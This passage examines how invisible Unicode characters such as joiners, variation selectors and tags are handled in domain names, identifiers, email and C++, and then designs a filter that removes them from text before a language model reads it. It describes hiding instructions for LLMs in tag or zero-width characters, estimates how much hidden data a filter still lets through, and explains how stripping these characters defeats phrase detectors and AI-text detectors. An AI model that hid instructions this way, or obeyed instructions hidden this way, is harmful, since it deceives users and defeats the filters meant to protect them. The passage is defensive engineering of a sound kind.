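Some browsers produced the second label, the one for a man and a laptop as separate emoji, so a person who clicked a link could reach someone else's site. Raffensperger argued that registries should decide which names are valid and that browsers should just look them up. According to the post, no registry let people register the same Indic name separately with and without a ZWNJ, so it was unclear how many real domains benefited from the rules.

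That question is hard to answer, because nobody in these exchanges gives a count of domains with joiners. Joiners can distinguish the words for "a letter" and "names of", or the Marathi words for "valleys" and "ocean", although Raffensperger doubted that they ever resolved an ambiguity. The better argument against joiners is that few people need both words in such a pair as domain names.

Henri Sivonen, a Mozilla developer, raised two problems in replies in December 2024. The first was that UTS #46 deletes the emoji variation selector U+FE0F before it checks joiners (Sivonen, 2024). Many recommended emoji sequences contain that selector, so proper emoji support would require a much larger change than switching off one option. In a second comment, Sivonen questioned whether registries could be trusted to enforce the rules. They were supposed to manage the transition for ß, final sigma and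 the joiners, but the evidence suggested that it had not gone as promised. ICANN's policy would also bar every emoji from domain names, with or without a ZWJ, yet some top-level domains evidently allowed them.

IDNA2008 excludes symbols for reasons unrelated to joiners. Klensin gives the heart as an example. Unicode has several hearts, so someone who hears a web address read aloud cannot know which one to type, or whether a speaker who said "love" meant a heart at all. The URL standard is more lenient and accepts a single coffee-cup symbol as a label. The joiner check therefore blocks only some of the symbols that IDNA2008 excludes.

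Raffensperger (2024) answered that deleting U+FE0F does no harm, since every emoji can be identified without it. As a compromise, browsers could skip the joiner check for names already in "xn--" form. In a final comment, Raffensperger maintained that the check added almost no security and pointed to the other measures browsers take to protect the address bar.

WHATWG adopted nearly the same compromise in June 2026, but for a different reason. Van Kesteren (2026) explained that Chromium, the code behind Chrome, had never implemented the required validation for names already in ASCII. WebKit, which Safari uses, had implemented it but removed it to match Chromium. The standard now accepts any all-ASCII domain, even if the joiner check fails, an outcome van Kesteren called "rather unfortunate".

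| Form of the man technologist address | Before June 2026 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| The emoji itself | Rejected | Rejected |
| xn--1ugz855pfha | Rejected | Accepted, but not converted to the emoji for display |

An older set of browser tests on Searchfox, a tool for searching Mozilla's code, still lists failure as the expected result for both forms of a label consisting of a single ZWJ. Under the current standard, the encoded form would pass.

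The check still helps guard against impersonation. If someone managed to register "bank" with a hidden ZWNJ, a link to its encoded form would now work, but a browser that follows the standard would display the "xn--" label instead of "bank". Before the change, Sivonen (2026) objected that the code for looking up a name and the code for displaying it would no longer reject the same inputs. Sivonen had no specific attack in mind but expected that such a mismatch could lead to bugs.

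### Emoji first in the Ethereum Name Service

The Ethereum Name Service (ENS) made nearly the opposite choice. ENS lets people send cryptocurrency to a readable name ending in .eth instead of a long account number. A sender who picks a lookalike name usually cannot get the money back. Users discussed the danger in a forum thread called *Zero-width characters pose a security risk and existential threat to ENS*.

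Raffensperger, who was writing new software for ENS names, described an early version there. It deleted joiners that failed the context rules instead of reporting an error, because users can hardly edit a character they cannot see. Of Unicode's 6,235 test examples, the software accepted 684 that another library rejected. Joiners caused about half of those differences.

Silent deletion is safer here than in an ordinary document. Before any payment, the software converts the typed name to a standard form, and only that form has an owner. If every wallet deletes the same characters, a name with a hidden ZWNJ and the same name without it lead to the same account. But if only some wallets delete them, payments to the same typed name could go to different people.

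Emoji need a different rule, because deleting a ZWJ from an emoji can produce a different valid name. In *Zero-width characters pose a security risk and existential threat to ENS*, one participant quoted an early draft of UTS #46 that would have exempted recommended emoji sequences from the joiner check. The final version did not include the exemption. The participant then asked whether a family emoji and separate man, woman and boy emoji would be two distinct .eth names.

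A later design, described in *ENS Name Normalization*, keeps ZWJ only inside emoji sequences and allows no ZWNJ in a finished name. On an old phone that lacks the family picture, a name with the family emoji can still look the same as a name with the separate emoji for each member. As under IDNA2003, the Persian for "a letter", which is spelled with a ZWNJ, cannot have a name distinct from the same letters without it.

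By 2023, Raffensperger had turned this work into a standard for ENS. It combined Unicode's emoji and domain rules with a much smaller set of characters that left out most punctuation, obsolete letters and many ligatures. It also blocked some lookalikes that other systems would only warn about, such as "rn", which is easy to mistake for "m".

### Rejecting a name and filtering a sentence

Domain registries can use narrow rules because rejecting a label does little harm. The applicant sees the refusal and can try another spelling. Someone who wants *āzād-mard* as a domain can leave out the ZWNJ or use a hyphen, and someone in Sri Lanka can choose a word without a conjunct. Rejection doesn't alter the label the applicant typed or anyone else's text.

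If a domain rule refuses a correct spelling, the applicant can retype the name in a minute. The person who wrote a Persian web page can't retype a word that fails a language model's input filter, because they aren't there when an agent fetches the page. The same mistake can then leave a reader with the wrong word, so the filter has to accept correct spellings that the domain rules can safely refuse, such as the Bengali "rash".

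## Context rules for joiners in identifiers

An identifier is a string that a system uses to refer to one particular thing, such as a domain name, a user name or the name of a variable in a program. Software compares identifiers code point by code point, so it can distinguish two that differ only by an invisible character, but people can't. If a chat service lets someone register "maria" with a ZWNJ after the "r", messages from that account seem to come from Maria. In a program, a contributor could add a variable whose name looks identical to that of the variable holding the result of a password check, and a reviewer would think the code tested the real one.

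The Unicode Consortium's security standard, UTS #39, warns that forbidding both joiners entirely makes it impossible to write common words in some languages correctly. It advises systems that want natural-looking names to accept joiners only where "modern, customary usage" needs them, as in newspapers, street signs and company names. This excludes liturgical, archaic and teaching uses, so these systems need not accept a user name that contains a Devanagari half form on its own, as a textbook might show it.

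Leroy and Davis (2022), in *Proposed changes to Unicode properties and reports for source code handling*, write that the resulting rules should permit joiners where normal text requires them, exclude as many as possible of those that make no visible difference, and be simple enough to write as regular expressions.

### The three conditions

UTS #39 permits a joiner if it meets one of three conditions, labelled A1, A2 and B. In the patterns below, an asterisk means "any number, including none".

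| Condition | Permits | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | ZWNJ that breaks a cursive connection | `LJ T* ZWNJ RJ` |
| A2 | ZWNJ in a conjunct | `L M* V M1* ZWNJ M1* L` |
| B | ZWJ in a conjunct | `L M* V M1* ZWJ`, with no `D` straight after |

Each symbol stands for a class of characters that software can look up in Unicode's data.

| Symbol | Characters |
|---|---|
| LJ | Those that can connect forward (dual-joining or left-joining) |
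| RJ | Those that can connect backward (dual-joining or right-joining) |
| T | Those that are transparent to joining, such as Arabic vowel marks |
| L | Letters of any script |
| V | Viramas |
| M | Nonspacing marks, which take up no room of their own, such as the dot under some Devanagari letters |
| M1 | Nonspacing marks that normalization can reorder, such as the accents of Vedic Sanskrit |
| D | Vowel signs that attach to a consonant |

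In all three patterns, the matching characters must also belong to a single script, apart from those that many scripts share, and must be in NFC, the normalized form that stores "é" as one code point.

The next table tests each condition on one string that passes and one that fails.

| Condition | Passes | Fails | Reason for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Persian "a letter": heh, ZWNJ, alef | Persian *āzād-mard*: dal, ZWNJ, meem | Dal never connects forward |
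| A2 | Malayalam "eyewitness": ka, virama, ZWNJ, sa | The first part of that word alone: ka, virama, ZWNJ | No letter follows |
| B | Sinhala *śrī*: sha, virama, ZWJ, ra | Bengali "rash": ra, ZWJ, virama, ya | No virama comes before the ZWJ |

A2 requires a letter on both sides of the ZWNJ because the ZWNJ is there to keep two consonants from joining. At the end of a word the virama is visible anyway, so adding a ZWNJ after it would change the code points but not the appearance.

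B doesn't require a letter after the ZWJ, so it allows the older spelling of the Malayalam *avan* ("he"), which ends in na, virama and ZWJ. It rules out a vowel sign immediately after the ZWJ, where the virama would remove the consonant's vowel and the sign would then add another.

The conditions still reject some ordinary spellings, such as that of the Bengali word. The consortium therefore lets more advanced software accept two other patterns, because text that fits them usually looks different without the joiner. Each pattern is a letter, a joiner, a virama and another letter, in that order, with ZWJ as the joiner in one and ZWNJ in the other. "Rash" fits the ZWJ pattern, as does the Kannada full ra. Software that claims to follow the security profile must document any patterns it adds.

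### Stricter than the domain-name rules

The Unicode Consortium used to describe these conditions as similar to CONTEXTJ, the test for joiners in domain names, but version 18.0, dated 27 August 2026, describes them as more restrictive. It also narrows A1, which allowed transparent marks on both sides of the ZWNJ in version 17.0 and now allows them only before it.

The likely reason for the change is that a vowel mark after a ZWNJ still belongs to the letter before it. A heh followed by a vowel mark and a ZWNJ should therefore look the same as a heh followed by a ZWNJ and the mark, and normalization doesn't swap the two. The old A1 accepted both orders, so it permitted two names that looked alike. The new A1 accepts only the order in which people normally type. Persian writers seldom type vowel marks, so the change should affect them very little.

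| Characters | UTS #39, version 17.0 | UTS #39, version 18.0 | CONTEXTJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| heh, ZWNJ, vowel mark, alef | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Malayalam ka, virama, ZWNJ, end of name | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Latin A, Devanagari virama, ZWNJ, Latin B | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Sinhala sha, virama, ZWJ, vowel sign | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Devanagari ka, virama, Vedic accent, ZWNJ, ssa | Pass | Pass | Fail |

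The string with the Latin letters matches A2's pattern, so only the single-script requirement rejects it. A developer who copied the pattern but forgot that requirement would accept the string.

The last row is an exception to the Unicode Consortium's conclusion that any identifier that meets its conditions also passes CONTEXTJ. As printed, patterns A2 and B allow an accent between the virama and the joiner, but CONTEXTJ requires the virama to come immediately before the joiner. This case is so rare that it will hardly matter to a registry, but a program that has to satisfy both sets of rules should run both tests.

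### Sequences that pass and look the same

The conditions reduce the number of lookalikes but don't eliminate them. Tamil, which rarely needs a joiner, is the consortium's example.

தமிழ்நாடு, the name of the state of Tamil Nadu, contains a consonant with a visible virama followed by another letter. Rule A2 allows a ZWNJ after that virama, and rule B allows a ZWJ there, but neither changes how the name looks in ordinary fonts. Three different strings therefore pass the rules and look the same. A name with four such places would have 81 versions.

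The consortium is less sure about a joiner before a virama. It acknowledges that the joiner makes a visible difference in some scripts, but says it is unclear whether the difference matters enough in identifiers to keep the joiner.

A1 also doesn't restrict which transparent characters can come before a ZWNJ. Most invisible characters are transparent to joining, including variation selectors and tags, so a whole hidden sentence could sit between a heh and a ZWNJ, and the ZWNJ would still pass. This is harmless in identifiers because the security profile blocks those characters separately. Anyone who reuses A1 elsewhere needs a separate check for them.

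Emoji need their own exception because a ZWJ between two emoji meets none of the conditions. In UAX #31, the annex on identifiers, Davis and Leroy define an optional emoji profile that accepts the recommended sequences as units. A programming language could adopt this profile and ban invisible characters everywhere else. The black cat emoji would then be a legal name, alone or after "BIG", but an A joined to a B by a ZWJ would not.

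### Into the general syntax

UTS #39 used to list the joiners among its exceptionally allowed characters. The Unicode Consortium removed them in version 15.0, released in 2022, so software that follows the security profile now rejects joiners by default. A developer who wants to allow them has to declare the change and should apply A1, A2 and B.

UAX #31 defines a more general syntax, which many programming languages adopt. An identifier starts with a letter and continues with any characters with the XID_Continue property, mainly letters, digits and marks. The joiners originally lacked this property. A language could add them, but under the annex it was also supposed to check their context.

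In October 2022, Leroy and Davis proposed giving the joiners the property and dropping the context checks from the annex. They pointed out that all 256 general variation selectors already had it, although most have no visible effect in almost any context. Unicode had left the joiners out only because it classed them as format characters and the selectors as marks. As a result, Rust and Python accepted selectors in names but rejected the joiners that Persian needs.

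They also thought that treating joiners specially gave the false impression that names without them contained nothing invisible. The consortium could not make the syntax consistent by removing the variation selectors, because its stability policy forbids taking characters out of XID_Continue. Any language that relied on the syntax alone was already open to spoofing, so allowing two more invisible characters would hardly change the risk. Rust's compiler, by contrast, already warned about characters that the security profile restricts, and would warn about joiners too.

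The consortium adopted the change in version 15.1, in 2023, and left the context checks to UTS #39. But the annex still advises developers to remove joiners and variation selectors from general-purpose identifiers unless a particular field needs them, because both are meant to change how text is displayed but are not guaranteed to do so. This confused people because the default syntax includes the joiners, while the advice is usually to remove them.

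### The argument over C++

C++ was one of the languages affected. It had allowed nearly every Unicode character in names since 2011, but C++23 switched to the syntax in UAX #31, which did not include joiners at the time. The C++ standard's annex *Conformance with UAX #31* stated that the context checks did not apply because the language did not allow format characters in identifiers.

In January 2024 Corentin Jabot, who works on the Clang compiler, noticed that Unicode 15.1 had reversed this. Given the security implications, Jabot was surprised that a language now had to opt out of ZWJ instead of opting in, and guessed that the change was meant to help with Sanskrit. Jabot suggested that C++ either exclude all default-ignorable characters or require compilers to apply parts of UTS #39, though the second option would be a considerable burden on compiler writers.

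C++ had deferred to Unicode so that its committee would never have to discuss individual characters again, and Jens Maurer (2024) saw no reason to reconsider that decision. But the earlier approach had been opt-in, and Maurer found it "a bit discomforting" to change direction in a minor revision.

Leroy (2024) answered that joiners are part of the spelling of modern languages, including Persian. The change did not affect security, because variation selectors had always been allowed in names and have a visible effect even more rarely than joiners do.

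The question went to SG16, the committee's study group for Unicode. In February, SG16 (2024) circulated an agenda with two options: accept the joiners, or adopt a profile that excluded them along with many other characters. One person replied that Clang had already accepted them, because deviating from Unicode seemed unwise after so much work to follow it. According to the minutes of the 21 February meeting, the chair asked for arguments against accepting the change, and SG16's members offered none.

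The old ban on joiners appeared in an annex that, as Maurer (2024) pointed out in the discussion of the agenda, only describes the language. The binding rule, elsewhere in the standard, allows any character with the property XID_Continue, so the annex's sentence became wrong when Unicode gave the joiners that property. *Update Annex E onto Unicode 16* (Downey, 2025) proposed deleting the sentence, and a later draft of *Conformance with UAX #31* no longer contains it.

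Excluding joiners would have dealt with only a small part of the security problem that reasonably worried Jabot. Leroy (2025), in *Adjust identifier following new Unicode recommendations*, a paper about mathematical symbols in C++, gives the example of a variable named ǃnu, which begins with a letter for a click sound. The letter looks like an exclamation mark, which means "not" when it comes before a name in C++. Leroy argues that the definition of an identifier cannot be the place to prevent spoofing. Defences have to change as people learn more about which characters look alike, but a program that compiles today should still compile next year. Editors and compilers can issue warnings instead, and change them whenever the data improves.

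This works for a programming language because a programmer can read the warning and decide what to do. C++ can therefore leave A1, A2 and B out of its grammar, but a domain registry needs CONTEXTJ because people who click on links have no compiler to warn them.

### Ignoring a character without deleting it

A system can also keep joiners for display and ignore them in comparisons. Davis and Leroy recommend this wherever a system shows a name in one form and compares it in another, as many systems already do with capital letters. A service can show "Maria" as the user typed it but compare it as "maria", so nobody else can register "MARIA". If it also ignores default-ignorable characters when comparing names, nobody else can register "maria" with a ZWNJ either.

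A Persian user can then have نامه‌ای ("a letter") as a user name, correctly spelled on every screen, but nobody else can take نامهای ("names of"). That seems a minor restriction for user names, and the approach also stops all the Tamil lookalikes without any knowledge of Tamil. The approach doesn't suit C++, which compares names in NFC. NFC keeps joiners, so the two Persian words are different variables there.

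UTS #39 uses the same idea in its test for lookalikes, which reduces each string to what the standard terms a skeleton:

1. Decompose the string, so that "é" becomes "e" plus an accent.
2. Remove every default-ignorable character.
3. Replace each remaining character with a standard representative of everything that looks like it. The Cyrillic "а" becomes a Latin "a", for example, and "œ" becomes "oe".
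4. Decompose the result again.

The test treats two strings as lookalikes if they have the same skeleton. The full version first puts the characters in their on-screen order, so a direction mark affects that order before the test removes it. In a right-to-left paragraph, adding an LRM after "c++" moves the plus signs, so the test treats the strings with and without the mark as different. In a left-to-right paragraph, it treats them as the same.

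| Pair | Same skeleton? | Can a reader tell them apart? |
|---|---|---|
| "bank" with and without a ZWNJ | Yes | No |
| "paypal" in Latin letters and with two Cyrillic а's | Yes | No |
| Persian "a letter" and "names of" | Yes | Yes, in a good font |
| The Tamil word *shri*, spelled with sha or with sa | No | No, on some common systems |

The test wrongly flags the Persian pair. The Unicode Consortium accepts that the test is sometimes too broad, because a finer measure of similarity would need far more computation and data. The test misses the Tamil pair because the data can't record that two sequences look alike. Sha and sa normally look quite different, but in this word the whole cluster can take the same shape with either letter. Neither spelling contains an invisible character, so a context rule for joiners wouldn't help.

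The consortium warns developers not to show skeletons to users or treat them as cleaned-up names. A skeleton is a mix of scripts used only for comparison, and it can change with each version of Unicode. Shill and Nandi's experiment showed that rewriting text with Unicode's full list of look-alikes can damage even clean English.

### Display names in email

A single line of an email can contain three kinds of text, and UTS #39 has a different rule for each. In `"Joey" <joe31834@gmail.com>`, `Joey` is a display name, which the sender can choose freely, `joe31834` identifies a mailbox, and `gmail.com` is a domain name.

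| Part | Joiners | Direction marks | Stateful direction controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display name | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Mailbox | Not allowed by default | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Domain | Domain-name rules apply | Not allowed | Not allowed |

The display name is not used to identify anyone, so it can contain mixed scripts, emoji and correctly spelled Persian names. The rule bars only the stateful controls, which a sender could use to scramble the real address after the name.

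Even without stateful controls, a display name in Hebrew or Arabic can mix with the address on screen. The consortium suggests that mail programs put an isolate around each part to prevent this. The sender then cannot use the controls, but the program displaying the message can, because it can tell where each part begins and ends.

A display name must also be in NFC, with no more than four nonspacing marks in a row and never the same one twice in a row. The limits on marks are presumably meant to stop people from stacking accents until they cover the neighbouring lines. Variation selectors count as nonspacing marks, so the limits also break up long messages written in them. Tags are format characters, so the limits don't apply to them, and a name that follows the display-name rule could still have a paragraph of hidden English after "Joey".

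The consortium also recommends that a mail program mark a suspicious address, for instance with a wavy underline, without changing it, since changing one character would make it a different address. In the display name, the program can filter out troublesome characters.

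## A context-aware filter for text that a model will read

A filter for prose can take most of its rules from the standards for identifiers and emoji. It deletes an invisible character unless the surrounding characters give it a function. For example, it keeps the ZWNJ in the Persian word for "a letter" but deletes one hidden in "bank". The joiner standards cover short names, so a filter for whole documents needs extra rules.

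### The rules and their sources

In the table, "extension" marks a rule that no published standard contains. Deleting every unlisted sequence from a document is also an extension, because the Unicode Consortium doesn't tell developers to do it.

| Character | Keep it when | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| ZWNJ or ZWJ | It meets A1, A2 or B, the conditions for joiners in identifiers | UTS #39 |
| ZWNJ or ZWJ | It stands between a letter and a virama, and another letter follows the virama | UTS #39, as an option |
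| ZWJ | It follows an Arabic-script letter that can connect forward, and no letter comes straight after it | Extension |
| ZWNJ | It stands between two Arabic-script letters, even if they would not connect, or between a letter and a ZWJ that the previous rule keeps | Extension |
| ZWJ, variation selector or tag in an emoji | The whole sequence is on the recommended list | Unicode's emoji data |
| Any other variation selector | Unicode's data or its registry of ideograph variants lists it with the character before it | Unicode's data |
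| LRM, RLM or ALM | The text contains right-to-left letters, the nearest visible character on at least one side is not a letter, and no other mark comes just before it | Extension |
| Embedding, override or isolate | The text contains right-to-left letters, and the control has its partner in the same paragraph | Extension, adapted from UTS #55 |
| Any other default-ignorable character | It has one of three local uses | Extension |

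The three local uses are a zero-width space between Thai, Lao, Khmer or Burmese letters, a combining grapheme joiner between two Hebrew vowel points, and a Mongolian vowel separator between Mongolian letters. The filter deletes everything else, including soft hyphens and stray tags.

The identifier conditions need two changes before they can be used on prose. The Unicode Consortium requires the characters around a joiner to be in NFC, but the filter doesn't normalize the text, because converting a document to NFC would erase some old forms of Japanese characters. The consortium also requires a single script. The filter applies this rule only to the few characters that a condition examines, since a paragraph may mix Persian and English.

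A direction mark between two letters can't change their order, because each letter has a direction. Text without right-to-left letters seldom needs direction characters, so the filter deletes them there. It reports every override, because overrides have few ordinary uses and can make a line read quite differently from the stored text.

If a stateful control has no closing character, the filter adds one at the end of the paragraph. The display stays the same, since the effect would end there anyway, but the added character keeps the control from affecting text that a program later adds to the same line. The Unicode Consortium uses a similar repair for comments in source code.

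### Pseudocode and data files

The filter works on a copy and leaves the original untouched.

```
clean(text):
  repeat until the text stops changing:
    protect every listed emoji sequence, longest match first

    # Pass 1: characters that a list can settle
    for each unprotected invisible character c:
      p = the character before c when this pass began
      variation selector:           keep if (p, c) is listed, else delete
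      joiner or direction control:  leave for pass 2
      anything else:                keep if it has a local use, else delete

    # Pass 2: characters that depend on their neighbours
    report every override
    if the text has no right-to-left letter:
      delete all direction marks and stateful controls
    else:
      delete direction marks that fail their rule
      delete closers that have no opener
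      add missing closers at the end of the paragraph
    shorten each run of one repeated joiner to a single joiner
    for each unprotected joiner:
      keep if a joiner rule permits it, else delete

  return the text and the reports
```

The order of the passes matters because A1 accepts a ZWNJ even if a hidden sentence separates it from the preceding letter. Pass 1 therefore removes the sentence before pass 2 checks the ZWNJ. The outer loop repeats the passes because a deletion can bring other invisible characters together, much as AWS's Java code repeats its deletion of tags.

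Shortening each run of ZWNJs to one protects text from people who press the key twice. If someone types the Persian word for "a letter" with two ZWNJs, neither ZWNJ has a letter on both sides, so without this step the filter would delete both and change the word to "names of".

The selector rule allows only one selector per character. A second selector follows another selector, and no list contains such a pair.

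Unicode publishes all the data the filter needs.

| File | What the filter takes from it |
|---|---|
| emoji-test.txt | Recommended emoji, with their incomplete forms |
| emoji-variation-sequences.txt | Symbols that have a plain and a colourful style |
| StandardizedVariants.txt | Selectors for mathematics, Mongolian, Myanmar and old forms of Chinese characters |
| IVD_Sequences.txt | Registered forms of Chinese characters |
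| DerivedJoiningType.txt | Which letters connect, and on which side |
| UnicodeData.txt | Letters, nonspacing marks, viramas and direction types |
| ScriptExtensions.txt and Scripts.txt | The script of each character |
| IndicSyllabicCategory.txt | The vowel signs that condition B excludes |
| DerivedCoreProperties.txt | Default-ignorable characters |

The emoji and ideograph files need regular updates, because an old copy makes the filter delete new sequences.

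The Unicode Consortium expects the joiner tests to take little computation because joiners are rare in identifiers. They are more common in Persian prose, where ZWNJ makes up about 1.5% of the characters in corrected text, so the program would run a test about once every 70 characters. Each test usually involves only a few neighbouring characters, so the tests should still take little computation compared with running a language model.

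### Mistakes on ordinary text

The next table shows the results of applying the rules by hand to fourteen legitimate uses of invisible characters. The middle column shows the results with only A1, A2, B and the lists of sequences, and the last column shows the results with every rule.

| Sample | Identifier conditions and lists | All rules |
|---|---|---|
| Persian "a letter" | Kept | Kept |
| Persian *āzād-mard* ("free man"), with a ZWNJ after dal | Deleted | Kept |
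| Abbreviation for Iran's solar Hijri calendar | Deleted | Kept |
| Arabic-script abbreviation with a ZWJ and then a ZWNJ | Deleted | Kept |
| Malayalam "eyewitness" | Kept | Kept |
| Sinhala *śrī* | Kept | Kept |
| Marathi "valleys" | Kept | Kept |
| Bengali "rash" | Deleted | Kept |
| Japanese place name Katsuragi | Kept | Kept |
| Family emoji | Kept | Kept |
| Flag of England | Kept | Kept |
| Ballet dancer emoji, with an emoji list from 2024 | Deleted | Deleted |
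| Flag of California | Deleted | Deleted |
| Kanji variant that only one company's font supports | Deleted | Deleted |
| Mistakes | 7 | 3 |

A filter that deletes every invisible character would make fourteen mistakes. These samples include many of the hardest cases, so three in fourteen is not a good estimate of the error rate on a typical page. In a Persian article with no emoji, the full filter might make no mistakes.

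The Persian error shows why identifiers and prose need different rules. The Unicode Consortium cites به‌روز (*be-ruz*, "update"), which becomes the name Behrooz without its ZWNJ. A1 accepts that ZWNJ. The consortium then adds a second ZWNJ after the vav, where it has no visible effect, and wants programming tools to warn about it. The warning makes sense in a program, because the typo has created a second variable that looks exactly like the first, and the programmer will get a baffling error message.

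The ZWNJ in *āzād-mard* has no visible effect either, but the writer typed it on purpose. Because the article won't be compiled as code, deleting the ZWNJ protects no one from a lookalike name, though it does remove a place where an attacker could hide something.

The calendar abbreviation fails because A1 covers only ZWNJ, and B permits ZWJ only after a virama. People can easily choose names without such an abbreviation, but newspapers have to print dates.

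A more lenient rule would preserve the ballet dancer emoji by keeping a single ZWJ between any two emoji, even if the combination isn't on the list. An attacker would gain little, since each gap between emoji could hide only one bit, the presence or absence of a ZWJ. California's flag is harder to accommodate. To accept it safely, the filter would need a list of valid region codes, and each black flag could then hide a choice among thousands of codes.

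A public list of variation sequences can't cover those defined only in a private font. An organisation that relies on such a font can add its sequences to its own copy of the filter, but other copies will still delete them. The model will then read the ordinary form of the character, which is usually good enough for answering a question but unsuitable for printing someone's name.

The filter also makes the opposite mistake of keeping characters that do nothing. It accepts most redundant joiners in Tamil, and it can't distinguish the deliberate ZWNJ in *āzād-mard* from a stray one after the vav in *be-ruz*.

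### How much could still be hidden

A defender can limit what an attacker could hide without knowing how the attacker would encode it. If the filter permits *k* different choices at some place in the text, that place carries at most log₂ *k* bits. Adding up the places gives an upper bound for the document:

`hidden bits ≤ log₂ k₁ + log₂ k₂ + … + log₂ kₙ`

| Place in the text | Permitted choices | Most it can carry |
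|---|---|---|
| A spot where a writer may type a ZWNJ or leave it out | 2 | 1 bit |
| A symbol with a plain style, a colourful style or no selector | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| A spot that may hold one of three direction marks or none | 4 | 2 bits |
| The kanji 邊, with one of its eight Adobe-Japan1 selectors or none | 9 | 3.2 bits |
| One general variation selector, if the filter allows all 256 | 256 | 8 bits, and the attacker can add more |

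At one ZWNJ per fifteen words, a 6,000-word Persian article has about 400 places where a careful writer would type one. Many writers leave some out, so an attacker could hide a bit at each place by including or omitting the ZWNJ without raising suspicion. That gives at most 400 bits, or 50 bytes, enough for one short English sentence. If variation selectors are unrestricted, 50 of them after a single emoji can hold the same amount, and an attacker could add 50,000.

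Extending the filter to spare the ZWNJ in *āzād-mard* raises the bound on hidden data. The filter would then permit a ZWNJ after every alef, dal, reh or vav that is followed by another letter, where readers can't see whether it is there. If the article has 2,400 such places, they could hold 300 bytes at one bit each.

If the filter keeps no more than 20 of these invisible ZWNJs per article, an attacker can use at most 20 of the 2,400 places. There are about 2¹⁶³ ways to choose them, so the bound on hidden data falls from 300 bytes to about 20. A writer who marks every compound would exceed the limit, but deleting the excess doesn't change the shape of any letter.

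The rule for direction marks is the weakest part of the filter. An Arabic page of 3,000 words has roughly 6,000 places next to a space, and at two bits each they could carry 1,500 bytes of hidden data. A stricter version would run the Bidirectional Algorithm with and without each mark and delete any mark that leaves the display unchanged. The same test works for a pair of stateful controls. The stricter version takes more computing time, and it would remove marks that software inserted as a precaution in case someone edits the line later.

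Japanese text also needs a limit on variation selectors. If a page has 1,000 kanji with two registered forms each, the filter permits three choices per kanji (no selector or either of two), which is enough to hide about 200 bytes. Ordinary Japanese prose contains almost no selectors, so a page with dozens of them is worth checking unless it is a list of names.

These bounds don't measure whether a model could read the message. Graves found that, without hints, models followed hidden instructions in at most 1.1% of trials when they had no tools and in 0% to 11% when they did. Those messages were much easier to find than single ZWNJs scattered through an article. A 12-character instruction took 96 zero-width characters in a row, or 12 tags, after the first word of an English question, and the filter would delete them all. Newer models may be better at decoding, so it is safer to assume that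 a model could read whatever fits within the bounds.

Graves suggests targeting the specific patterns attackers use, which would spare Indic scripts and emoji. This works until an attacker invents a new pattern. A filter based on legitimate uses needs more data, but an attacker can't get around it just by changing the encoding.

### Selective filters in use

Published tools that make exceptions tend to use simpler rules. *Institutional Books* (2026) describes a pipeline for text extracted from scanned pages. The pipeline removes U+200B and U+FEFF but keeps both joiners everywhere, because they carry meaning in Arabic, Persian and Indic scripts. This is sensible for printed books, where nobody could have hidden a digital message, but on web pages it would let an attacker insert any number of joiners.

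*L3Cube-MahaPOS* (2026), a Marathi dataset for software that labels parts of speech, comes closer to a context rule. It kept joiners that changed how the characters looked and removed redundant ones. This would preserve the difference between the Marathi words for "valleys" and "ocean".

UnicodeFYI's *Invisible Character Detection and Removal* includes a Python function for "context-aware removal". It keeps a ZWJ if at least one neighbour has a code point above U+1F000, where most emoji are. It deletes every ZWNJ by default, but keeps them all, in any language, if the developer turns on an option for Persian. Sinhala text loses its ZWJs with either setting. The function also lets through tags, which can encode hidden English text, because its list of invisible characters includes them only in a comment. A developer could easily copy the code and believe that it blocked such text.

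OpenReplay's *Invisible character cleaner*, a browser tool, has a separate switch for each class of character. Users can see what changed before they copy the result, which makes mistakes easier to catch. But a switch for all zero-width characters can't keep the ZWNJ in a Persian word while deleting one from an English word on the same page.

In one version of *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026), a detector flags whole texts as suspicious, and only those are cleaned. The cleaning step removes every format character, so it would damage Persian. The study compares this version with cleaning every text, using 583 texts, and also measures the damage to harmless ones. The detector will spare ordinary Persian documents only if it has learned what they look like.

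Chat services already treat invisible characters differently. In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026) placed 130 control and format characters between an "A" and a "B" and asked three chatbots to repeat the text.

| Service | Typed into the chat | Uploaded as a text file |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | All 130 came back | All 130 came back |
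| Le Chat | All 130 came back | Written-out codes came back instead |
| ChatGPT | 32 came back | 33 came back |

The test didn't include variation selectors. Li and colleagues also rebuilt six pipelines that prepare web text for training models. Five removed none of the 130 characters, and the sixth removed seven. Training data from such pipelines presumably includes plenty of Persian text with its ZWNJs intact, so a filter that keeps ZWNJs gives the model text that resembles its training data.

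### Alternatives to deletion

Developers don't have to choose between deleting a character and ignoring it. They can also keep several copies of the text for different purposes.

| Approach | Main cost | What the model should read |
|---|---|---|
| Stripped copy for detection | A second copy, and blindness to messages that stripping removes | The context-filtered text |
| Visible escapes | Longer text and broken words | Escapes for a security review, otherwise the context-filtered text |
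| Flagging | Someone's time, and false alarms | Nothing before the review if the agent can do serious harm, otherwise the context-filtered text |
| Rejection | The whole document | Nothing |
| Language-specific settings | Upkeep, and wrong guesses about the language | Text filtered for its own language |

#### A stripped copy for detection

Many security tools search for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", and a zero-width space in the middle of a word keeps the search from finding the phrase. Removing all invisible characters from a separate copy of the text, and searching that copy, solves this. The removal also damages Persian text, but this hardly matters because nobody reads the copy.

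Detectors of AI-written text benefit in the same way. *NormDetect* (2026) reports that adding zero-width characters to machine-written documents cut the share a detector caught from 75.5% to 2.0%, so its system scores a normalized version of the text. However, according to the paper, replacing look-alike letters everywhere also changes web addresses, code and names that people wrote.

A stripped copy is poor input for the model. The documentation for translit, a text-conversion library, shows its security setting turning Москва ("Moscow") into "mocĸвa". It recommends leaving text in its own script if it goes straight to a multilingual model.

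Stripping also hides some attacks from the detector. If an email contains an instruction written in invisible Unicode tag characters, stripping removes it and the detector receives only harmless text. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends inspecting both the raw and the cleaned text, raising an alert when they differ, and logging the removed characters. trackr.live's *Invisible Unicode Tags Smuggle Instructions Past Your LLM Filter* warns that a system that normalizes a message before storing it may destroy the evidence.

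For Persian, that comparison should use the context-filtered copy, which would differ from the original only where a character had no permissible use. A fully stripped copy of a 3,000-word article would differ in about 200 places, so the alert would go off for every well-spelled page.

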